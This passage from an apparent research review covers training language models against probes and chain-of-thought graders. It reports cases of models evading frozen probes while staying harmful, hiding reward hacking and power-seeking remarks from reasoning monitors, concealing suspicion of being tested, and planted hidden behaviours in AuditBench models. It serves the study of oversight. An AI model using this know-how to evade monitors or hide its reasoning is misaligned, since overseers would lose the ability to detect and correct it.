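| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections resolve false claims already made | 13 |

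The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained one made about 15.8. Inserting corrections as the model wrote reduced this to about 9.6, or about 7.4 after excluding the false claims that the corrections resolved.

Much of the 58 per cent reduction in false claims did not depend on training. The original model made about 31 per cent fewer false claims when given the same probe to flag them and the same way of inserting corrections. Having the model write 32 versions of each correction and letting the probes choose one also helped slightly, so training on the probes' rewards added roughly 25 points. That is still a substantial gain. When Prasad and colleagues instead trained the model directly on the labelled corrections and retractions, false claims fell by 39 per cent with the probes' help and the model's unaided rate did not change, although they evaluated only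 one seed.

The grading is a bigger concern because Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final answers, with largely the same prompts and tools. If Gemini wrongly rejects some kind of true claim, the probes learn the mistake, training rewards the model for retracting such claims, and the evaluation counts the retractions as improvements. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by auditing many of the labels by hand, but an independent fact-checker for the final answers would have been better.

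Their detailed results also show that training made the model more likely to retract true claims. The flagging probe wrongly picks out about one true claim per answer. The model kept 29 to 44 per cent of these claims before training and practically none afterwards, presumably because it was never rewarded for keeping a claim. The 58 per cent figure already accounts for this harm, but a user who asks about a true statement would still see the model retract it.

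In about 3 per cent of answers, an early mistaken correction also disrupted the rest of the answer. When asked about a real legal case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written. Without inserted corrections, the model made about 63 factual claims per answer, as many as before the training, so the training did not simply make it say less.

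### Frozen and refitted probes in the loss

Training a network with gradients through a probe gives it the most direct way to change the probe's score without changing its behaviour. Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B this way to predict toxic comments, penalising activations that a frozen probe classified as toxic. The share of toxic replies rose from 22 to 38 per cent without the penalty and to 35 per cent with it, a difference of three replies.

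In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026), Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Tübingen compared frozen and refitted probes. They fitted probes for harmful content on text that annotators had marked as safe or unsafe. In each training step, the model answered a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, and the loss penalised every token whose probe score was above −1. A KL term limited how much the model changed on ordinary requests. The researchers left the frozen probes unchanged and, after each step, trained the refitted probes further on the model's new activations for the original labelled text.

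Two models took part: Mistral 7B, which had no training in refusing harmful requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With frozen probes, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but both models continued to help with harmful requests. The researchers measured this with a score from 0 to 1 for how useful a harmful answer is. On 40 requests that had played no part in training or in choosing between versions of the model, the results for a single linear probe were:

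| Model | Before training | Frozen probe | Probe refitted at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

The difference comes from how the activations moved. The loss pushed down the score of every answer, harmful or not, and training under the frozen probe moved all the activations in the same direction, as in the first change to the two-activation layer. The harmful answers' scores fell below the cutoff, but the answers remained harmful. Such a shift doesn't lower the scores for long if the probe is refitted after every step. The refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees as the model changed, and the model's answers eventually changed too.

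The new answers were often not what a developer would want. At most 1 per cent were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that "bomb" can mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Some answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. When asked how to post fake reviews, one model counted upwards from 1. Broken text is harmless, so it improves the score, which partly explains Mistral's figure of 0.06. The models still answered harmless requests and kept at least 95 per cent of their original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

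The change may also be shallow. When Libon and colleagues trained one of the Llama models further on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, its score for harmful answers rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama model, with conventional safety training, stayed at 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training overrides the small set of weights that training on the probe's readings had changed.

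The honesty experiment produced more useful answers. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty that they refitted at every step. They tested it with MASK, a benchmark in which a model first states what it believes and is then pressured to say something else. An answer under pressure counts as honest if it does not contradict the stated belief. The trained model's answers stayed coherent. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, it pointed out that the fossils are real, whereas the original model invented whistleblowers.

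Training with one linear probe raised the share of honest answers from 0.47 to 0.63. With 16 probes, all of which had to classify an answer as honest, the share rose to 0.70 or 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The probes' labels came from a published collection of honest and deceptive answers, and a different model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, judged the outcome. The improvement therefore doesn't come from using the same grader to label the probes' data and judge the results.

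The reported gain in honesty is probably somewhat overstated, though. The researchers saved up to 30 versions of the model during training, used 100 MASK questions to pick the one that did best while keeping its other abilities, and reported its score on those same questions. If all 30 versions were equally honest and their errors were independent, the best score would still be about 0.10 too high. Because the versions all answered the same questions, the overstatement is probably smaller than that. It could explain a good part of the rise to 0.63 but not the rise to 0.75. The honesty results also come only from refitted probes, so they do not show whether a frozen probe would have failed here too.

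### What the old probe still measures

Training against a fixed probe can produce a model that evades it, but the probe sometimes remains useful. Cundy and Gleave found that their most deceptive models' answers scored just below the cutoff used in training. Many of these answers still scored well above truthful ones, so a lower cutoff would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

The same can happen when a probe drifts out of calibration during reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to predict from a model's activations whether a problem's answer can be derived, with positive scores meaning that it can. In ten runs whose behaviour had collapsed, the frozen probe's scores averaged 2 to 13 on problems with no derivable answer and 22 to 27 on the others. At the original cutoff of zero, it would classify the typical problem of either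 kind as derivable, even though its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99.

An AUROC close to 1 is therefore poor evidence that a probe still works at its existing cutoff. The probe's scores still separate the two classes, but the developer has to collect new labelled examples from the changed model to find out where the cutoff should now be. A developer who keeps the old cutoff would see no alerts and might conclude that the problem had gone.

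Reading the reward from a frozen copy of the model seems to preserve the old probes' accuracy better. In the Goodfire experiment, the probe that flags false claims caught 62 per cent of them before training and 61 per cent afterwards, although with inserted corrections its rate fell from 62 to 56 per cent. No reward depended on this probe, so it is closer to a held-out probe than to one used in training. But Prasad and colleagues also checked the probes that had supplied the rewards, and found them equally good at choosing between corrections whether they read the original model or the trained one.

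Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, report the same pattern for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its tests instead of solving the task. Letting gradients pass through the probe's score suppressed the hacking but made the original probe much less reliable. When no gradient passed through the score, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

### Fitting a new probe to the changed model

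If the old probe fails, an auditor can try to fit a new one. Wehner and Fritz tested this with three kinds of probe: those used in training, held-out probes fitted to the original model on separate data, and new probes fitted to the trained model. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Training | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
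| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | none | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from one probe | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from ten probes | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty from one probe somewhat lowered that probe's score, which was 0.974 on the model trained without a penalty, but a new probe worked as well as ever. Surprisingly, the probes did worst in the first row, where no probe was used in training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from a probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. That explanation is doubtful because the probe scored the original model's replies before training began, and DPO received only the resulting pairs of texts, just as it did from the classifier.

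Noise may be a better explanation. A probe fitted to the changed model should normally do at least as well as one fitted to the original, but in the first row it does much worse. A model that seldom writes toxic replies also provides few examples for fitting or testing a probe. If the effect is real, ordinary training on text can damage a probe that nobody trained on, so even a held-out probe needs to be checked again after training.

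These tests do have one advantage over later ones, because Wehner and Fritz recorded the activations while the trained model wrote its own replies, whereas Libon and colleagues used text that the trained model had not written. After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the model's activations for labelled examples and tested them on other examples from the same collection. For honesty, the new probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. For harmfulness, they reached 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89.

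This shows that the trained model still represents the difference between honest and dishonest text when it processes text written by others. An auditor wants to catch the model's own lies, and a quarter or more of its MASK answers were still dishonest. The training penalty applied to the model's own answers, so any damage to the representation might be greatest in those answers. Probe performance also varied with the material. On MASK itself, a new probe scored only 0.69 to 0.72 after training, but it had scored no more than 0.73 on the original model.

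Libon and colleagues give one example from the trained model's own writing. The model answered a request about bombs with another harmless recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores in that text to the word "bomb". They take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. It also suggests that the probe responds partly to the topic, which would make it less useful for telling a harmful answer from an evasive one.

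Their results bear on a guess by Neel Nanda, who had called for experiments like these. Nanda expected that refitting a probe during training would make the method more effective but also do more damage. After training against a frozen probe, researchers could probably fit a new one, but training against a repeatedly refitted probe might leave nothing in the model's activations that was easy to read.

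The first part of the guess was right for harmfulness, where success depended on refitting. After training against frozen probes, researchers could also fit new ones that reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. Refitting mostly did not cause the predicted damage. The closest result came from discarding the probe after each step and fitting a new one from scratch, which made some of the later layers harder to read.

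However, the experiments were short, with 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and a KL term held the model near its starting point. Training can easily move the activations, but removing a concept from every layer is presumably much harder, so the damage might take longer to develop. The tests on other people's text could also have missed it. The result is good evidence that brief training against refitted probes need not destroy what a linear probe can read, but weaker evidence about a run of thousands of steps.

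Refitting may also be unnecessary. In November 2026, Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment, taking the reward from a probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The probe was the average activation for harmful text minus the average for harmless text. At the same level of general ability, this method produced less harmful models than the continuously refitted probes they tested, and harmfulness was easier to monitor in the trained models. The frozen probes in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments may therefore have failed because they read activations that training could change, rather than because the probes stayed the same.

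## Released reasoning models whose reasoning was graded by accident

The experiments with probes were small and deliberate. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally done something similar to released models, with text instead of activations. During part of the training, the programs or models that assigned rewards could read the chain of thought. Because this was an accident, neither company had planned a comparison to test whether it changed what the models write.

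### What a chain of thought can show

A reasoning model uses its chain of thought much as a person uses scratch paper. To multiply 37 by 48, it might write that 37 × 50 is 1,850 and 37 × 2 is 74, so the answer is 1,776. These steps help the model compute the answer, and they also explain it to a reader.

The explanation can still be incomplete or wrong. The model might have reached the answer before writing the steps, or had a reason it never wrote down. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any leading model's reasoning is complete and accurate, because studies have found many cases where models leave out unflattering information.

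Anthropic instead makes the weaker claim that any long argument a model needs about a topic has to pass through the text, because the model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work in one forward pass. One piece of evidence is that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well after researchers paraphrased its reasoning, so the exact wording held no useful hidden information. Meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" does help the model slightly by giving it extra forward passes, but Anthropic believes that these allow almost no reasoning in which one step depends on another.

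If this is right, finding no sign of a hidden plan in the reasoning is good evidence against a complicated plan but poor evidence against a simple one. Anthropic notes that a model may not need much reasoning to do slightly worse on a test than it could. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring can fail even on tasks that require written reasoning. It distinguishes several levels of necessity, whereas earlier work treated reasoning as either necessary or unnecessary.

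Some of the most valuable evidence is also the easiest to lose in training. A model that writes "I would rather not be shut down" in the middle of a programming task can finish the program without that sentence, so if training discourages such remarks, the model can stop making them without doing the task any worse.

This is why developers try not to reward a model for what its reasoning says, just as some keep other detectors out of training. OpenAI showed the danger in March 2025 with the model that learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. Four months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that monitoring a model's reasoning may be a fragile form of oversight and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

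### The disclosures

A technical error at Anthropic gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a training task). The error affected only tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it in the chain of thought. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

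Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. A separate error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of Claude Opus 4 was also exposed to oversight during training, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

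Redwood argues that someone who read the exact input to the reward code for 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one faulty episode is 99.98 per cent. For an error in 0.01 per cent of episodes, the chance is 1 per cent. Redwood also suggests an automatic test, in which a program changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes.

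OpenAI found its own errors by scanning past runs with an automatic system it had built to detect training on the chain of thought. Graders had read the reasoning in runs for several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. (A grader is a language model that scores a transcript, and the score contributes to the reward.) For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Even well-informed outsiders had not noticed the errors, since Redwood had praised OpenAI in an earlier post on Anthropic for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning free of training pressure.

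The figures of 8 and 1.5 per cent measure how often graders received the reasoning, not how much it affected the reward. A program that receives the reasoning but only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total will give the same reward whatever the reasoning contains. A preference model, which scores text by how much people would like it, may well give a lower score if the reasoning contains an ugly remark. Anthropic says that preference models received the reasoning in some cases. The percentages also can't be compared as measures of damage, since a grader whose scores depend heavily on the reasoning in 1.5 per cent of episodes could do more harm than one whose scores barely depend on it in 8 per cent.

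### Scoring what a monitor can predict

To look for damage, OpenAI relied mainly on a score that its researchers had developed earlier. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict some property of a model's actions, such as whether it cheated. They measure it with

g-mean² = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate),

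where the true positive rate is the share of cheating that the monitor flags and the true negative rate is the share of honest work that it leaves alone. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

They chose this formula because different models cheat at different rates, as does a single model at different points in its training. Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of transcripts with cheating and clears 90 per cent of honest ones. If half of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, its F1 is 0.90. If only 50 do, the monitor raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and its F1 drops to 0.47 even though neither the monitor nor the reasoning has got worse. The product of the monitor's two rates is 0.81 in both cases.

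The score also depends on the monitor. A model that reasoned honestly in French would score badly with a monitor that couldn't read French.

Every test needs a correct answer that does not come from the reasoning, and Guan and colleagues have three ways to get one. Intervention tests change something in the prompt and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, the model diagnoses a patient from a set of symptoms, with or without the patient's opinion of what is wrong. If the opinion makes the model more likely to choose the patient's suggested diagnosis, the monitor should find signs of the opinion's influence.

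Process tests use problems with only a few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a particle, given how far it travels and how long it lives, and experts listed every combination of theorems that would lead to the answer. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of these combinations, so the monitor should be able to find that combination in the reasoning. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model used none of them, because it may have used the right theorems and made an arithmetic mistake. These tests therefore measure only the true positive rate.

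In outcome-property tests, the result is enough to show what the model did. For example, if a programming task is impossible but the tests pass, the model must have tampered with something.

Intervention tests are harder to interpret because a model may choose the suggested answer even when the suggestion didn't influence it. Suppose a model guesses at random among four answers, so it picks any given one 25 per cent of the time. With a hint, it follows the hint 80 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses, so it gives the hinted answer 85 per cent of the time. The hint caused 80 of those 85 points, or 94 per cent of the hinted answers. But an observer who knows only the rates of 25 and 85 per cent can be sure only that the hint caused at least 60 points, or 71 per cent of the hinted answers. Guan and colleagues give a monitor the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least 71 per cent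 of them.

This is a fair way to treat the monitor, but it makes the score less sensitive to change. In the example, if a quarter of the signs of influence vanished from the reasoning, the monitor would flag 71 per cent of the hinted answers instead of 94, but its sensitivity would still count as perfect. Small effects are also a problem. During the training of OpenAI's o3 model, the score on one test fell as the intervention's effect shrank almost to nothing, and Guan and colleagues attributed the fall to noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later released most of the tests, along with a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to this problem.

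Guan and colleagues also checked whether the score would reveal damage they had caused on purpose. They rewarded one model, about the size of o4-mini, for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score dropped sharply, at first because it wrote much less and later because it filled the space with single words such as "Weasel". They penalised another model for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Its score fell slightly on the impossible programming tasks but did not decline generally across the 13 evaluations. They suspect that the penalty rarely applied because the three topics seldom came up in training.

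The second result is encouraging because it suggests that accidentally grading reasoning in a narrow set of cases doesn't make a model hide its reasoning everywhere. But the overall score can miss a narrow effect. If one of 13 evaluations falls by 0.13 and the rest don't change, the average falls by only 0.01.

### OpenAI's search for damage

OpenAI first compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning. These scores agreed about as often as those from two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Access therefore had no large effect on the rewards, but the comparison could miss an effect smaller than the ordinary disagreement between graders. Redwood Research points out that if two graders without access disagree 3 per cent of the time, nobody would notice a further 1 per cent caused by the reasoning.

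OpenAI then tracked the monitorability score through the affected stages of training and found that it stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the score was again unaffected.

Finally, OpenAI ran experiments that used various amounts of reinforcement learning to put pressure on the reasoning, for instance to appear more confident, but the reasoning did not change. All but one of the experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the training of any affected model had. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties that OpenAI tested. But OpenAI had not tested whether such pressure removes occasional remarks, which a model may learn to stop making much faster than it learns a new tone.

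### A remark in one transcript out of a thousand

Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees with the conclusion of OpenAI's account. The reviewer had seen an early draft, and OpenAI added information to it in response to the reviewer's questions. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80 per cent of the extra worry the news had caused about deploying these models. Most of the remaining worry comes from a scenario that none of OpenAI's published checks would detect.

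Suppose that in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power, and the grader lowers the reward only in those episodes. During training, the model learns to leave out the remark, but nothing else about its reasoning changes.

Comparing the graders would miss this, because they disagree in only one episode out of a thousand. The monitorability score would also miss it, and so would a larger set of similar tests. Each of those tests needs some behaviour that reveals the right answer without the reasoning, such as a tampered file or a changed diagnosis, and a goal that the model mentions but hasn't acted on produces no such behaviour.

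If the remark originally appeared in 0.1 per cent of transcripts, an auditor searching for it directly would have to read about 3,000 without finding it to reject chance at the usual 5 per cent level. The auditor would also need to know the original rate, which requires a search of transcripts from before the training took effect. OpenAI may have done this, since it has monitors that look for anomalies. Its staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share the reason.

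The size of the run determines whether so few episodes could teach a model anything. In the scenario, the penalty applies to 1.5 per cent of 0.1 per cent of episodes, which is 15 in a million. (The review says 150 in a million, apparently by mistake.) The reviewer guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens. The penalised episodes would then still contain about 150 million tokens. The reviewer argues that even a tiny fraction of a commercial run may exceed the training in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. The corrected figure weakens this argument but does not refute it, and only the company knows the actual size of the run.

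The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the grading made these models stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things. If it did, a monitor would probably still catch a harmful act, because the model would have to reason about how to carry it out. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had such goals. Later models trained on its output might also learn both the goals and the habit of not mentioning them.

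How convincing OpenAI's case is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer says the conclusion looks very reasonable if OpenAI's staff had good evidence for everything they asserted without proof. A reader who suspected them of publishing only favourable results would not find the conclusion convincing at all.

### What a steady score rules out

The effect of OpenAI's evidence can be put in terms of likelihood ratios. The figures in this table are invented, but they follow the shape of Redwood's argument:

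| Effect of the grading on the reasoning | Probability beforehand | Chance of a steady score | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| General loss of monitorability | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| Loss of rare remarks only | 4% | 90% | 5% |

The probability of some kind of damage falls from 20 to about 6 per cent, almost entirely because a general loss is now so unlikely. A steady score is equally likely whether the model has lost only its rare remarks or nothing at all, so it doesn't help distinguish those two cases.

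Even the 5 per cent in the middle row requires some care. A score can stay level because nothing happened or because two changes cancelled out. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during the training of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early on and then mostly held steady, with a considerable dip midway for Codex Max, and it tended to rise and fall with the length of the reasoning. So if a model learns to write more while a grader discourages frank reasoning, its score may barely move.

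Repeating the training without the error would settle that question, because the two runs would differ only in the error. The rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is therefore better evidence than the steady score of GPT-5.4 Thinking. But a rerun only helps identify the cause of a change. Both runs were judged by the same score, so comparing them wouldn't reveal a change that doesn't affect the score.

Google did find damage in a comparison published in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The card analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training had access to the reasoning. Over the run, features of the solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while words about hacking became 61 per cent rarer. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.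 In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, that share stayed about the same.

Someone who followed only the wording of the reasoning in the first run would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. Google could detect the increase because it could recognise hacking in the solutions without reading the reasoning. One pair of small runs is limited evidence, and the result does not show that the larger accidents had the same effect. But OpenAI's tests on impossible programming tasks should detect a change of this size, so the steady score is more reassuring about ordinary reward hacking than about goals that a model never acts on.

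Anthropic has published no such comparison for Mythos Preview, so odd features of its reasoning are hard to interpret. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, according to interpretability tools, the model suspected it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. This is evidence that its reasoning leaves out something important, but hardly evidence that the grading error caused the omission. The model might have left the suspicion out anyway, and forming such a suspicion takes little reasoning. Comparing the model with Opus 4.6 doesn't help, since the same error affected both.

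Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk reports do not rely much on the chain of thought, so this uncertainty weakens Anthropic's safety case less than it otherwise might have.

### Other reasons for reasoning to become less informative

Accidental grading is one of several things that can make reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists others, including reasoning in activations instead of text, and adds another, rewards that fail to capture what developers want. Because the same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, a reward for polite answers may also make the reasoning more polite. One author of Redwood's post on Anthropic guesses that this kind of spillover explains more of the silence in Anthropic's models than the accidents do.

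Models can also inherit habits from earlier models. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic had it imitate transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves imitated earlier ones, going back to models whose training gave some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing a grader therefore does not restore the model to what it would have been without such incentives, and nobody has a version whose training history is free of them.

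OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies these slower causes using two proxies for monitorability. One is how well a model performs without written reasoning. The other is controllability, how well a model can follow instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A model that is good at both could do more work without writing it down and choose what a monitor reads.

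Models performed better without reasoning after some architecture changes and when they had lower perplexity, meaning the underlying model was better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and performance without reasoning, and wants all leading developers to publish the figures for their models.

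These trends have moved fast. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, and that more post-training quickly reduced it. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra succeeded in controlling its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models on mathematics problems without written reasoning. It found that Astra had a 50 per cent chance of solving problems that should take 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

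Astra also scored lower than Sol on monitorability. OpenAI attributes this mostly to Astra's shorter, less informative reasoning, since the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more, though not in every test. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded from its own pre-release testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

This makes accidents harder to study. If a new model is less monitorable than the last one, the cause might be that its reasoning was graded, or the model might need to write less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish a separate indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring requires. The conditions form a chain, so when several indicators change together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed, though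 it may not show why.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also be able to make it more informative. Developers can get some of this benefit without training. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability improved substantially when they asked a model follow-up questions and let the monitor read the model's reasoning about those too.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage at the end of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for reasoning *c* and output *y* is the average of

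log p(y | c) − log p(y).

Suppose a model answers yes to half of a set of questions, and its answers can be predicted from its reasoning with 90 per cent accuracy. The reasoning then provides 0.53 bits of information about each answer, out of a possible 1. The method needs no labels or monitor, so the model does not learn what any particular monitor overlooks.

Bakker and Anwar tried the training on three models that researchers had deliberately made less monitorable by compressing their reasoning, training them against a monitor, or training them further on made-up documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without these changes, the training helped both monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

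High mutual information alone would not show that a person can follow the reasoning. A model could in principle earn the reward by using a private code for its answers, like the single pixels that signaled "cat" or "dog" to a predictor. The improvement in the monitors' predictions is better evidence, because the monitors took no part in the training and so had no chance to learn such a code. The reward also favors only reasoning that helps predict the output, so it gives a model no reason to resume mentioning a goal that doesn't affect its answers. Redwood fears that the accidental grading removed remarks of this kind.

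## Test designs that restore independence

Like Bakker and Anwar's separate monitors, several other tests of a model rely on something that training could not have shaped, such as a fault the testers planted or data nobody has looked at yet. These tests fail when that element shares something with what it is meant to check.

### Models built with a known fault

Testers can build a model with a known fault and try the explanation method on it. They then know the right answer from how they built the model, rather than from the data or labels that shaped the explanation.

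Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network was 97 per cent accurate on pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal in them, so it had certainly learned to use the background. They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that put all the importance on the background. The similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods and below 0.08 for the other two.

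The testers also tried a looser ideal, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. The two methods that had done worst now scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98. So even when testers know the fault, they may not know what a correct map of it looks like. The looser ideal is also less independent, because it contains some of the output it grades.

The maps didn't reveal every fault. When the researchers flipped the labels of a tenth of the training images, the map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map from a network that had learned the right label (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99). Participants in a 54-person study firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the network that used the backgrounds, and some still recommended it.

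Testers who plant a fault also have an advantage over auditors because they know what to look for. In the 2022 experiments with hospital tags, Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps could confirm a visible shortcut only if the user already suspected it.

### Planted behaviour in language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) hide the fault from the auditor. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some versions by training on conversations that demonstrate it, and in others by training on made-up documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder form of this training only showed the model good evasive answers, while the stricter form also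 penalised confessions.

The auditor is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questions the target and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which has another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read activations helped with some models, but none did as well as the best tools that used only the target's text.

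Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents with milder concealment, but 22.2 per cent for models trained on conversations with stricter concealment. In the harder group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than no tool. A company that tested its tools only on the easier models would badly overestimate how well the tools work.

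Some of that gap may come from how the researchers developed the tools. They set aside 12 models for development, all with the milder concealment, but kept them in the final results. One of the 12 is the main success story for a tool that reads activations, which raised detection of that model's hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The tool may well be that useful, but a result on a model not used to develop it would have been better evidence.

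It is less clear whether any of these results carry over to faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a network, so behaviour that emerges more diffusely may be harder to find. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. For lies that the models told without instruction, its AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.72.

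An overall score would hide this failure because only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive test answers were spontaneous. If a detector's AUROC were 0.99 on the instructed lies and 0.53 on the spontaneous ones, its overall AUROC would still be 0.97.

*Did you lie?* (2026) addresses another weakness of planted lies, which is that a false answer may be an honest mistake. It uses 13 models that discuss their hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it when asked, so the denial is plainly a lie. But a model that writes down its secret may be an unusually easy case. Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, where a model deceives people to further its own aims. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), researchers can't yet test whether any detector works on this kind of deception. Detectors fitted to simpler lies may still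 generalise well to it.

### A second instrument with different errors

If training has shaped an explanation, or the network's design guarantees that the explanation affects the output, a tester can check it with a second method that the training or design has not influenced. For example, the tester can submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the address and compare the decisions. If the explanation comes from a selector, a model that picks out the important features, the tester can use an evaluator trained on random subsets of features instead of the selector's choices. This evaluator never learns to read predictions that the selector has encoded in its choice of features.

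The value of a second instrument depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the developer in MacDermott's example, where one model in ten is good, has two detectors that each pass 90 per cent of good models and 10 per cent of bad ones. If *p* is a detector's pass rate for one kind of model and *ρ* is the correlation between the two detectors' results on models of that kind, the share that passes both is

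*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With independent errors, 0.81 of the good models and 0.01 of the bad ones pass both. With a correlation of 0.5, the shares are 0.855 and 0.055. For 1,000 models, 100 of them good, this gives:

| Test | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Good share of those that pass |
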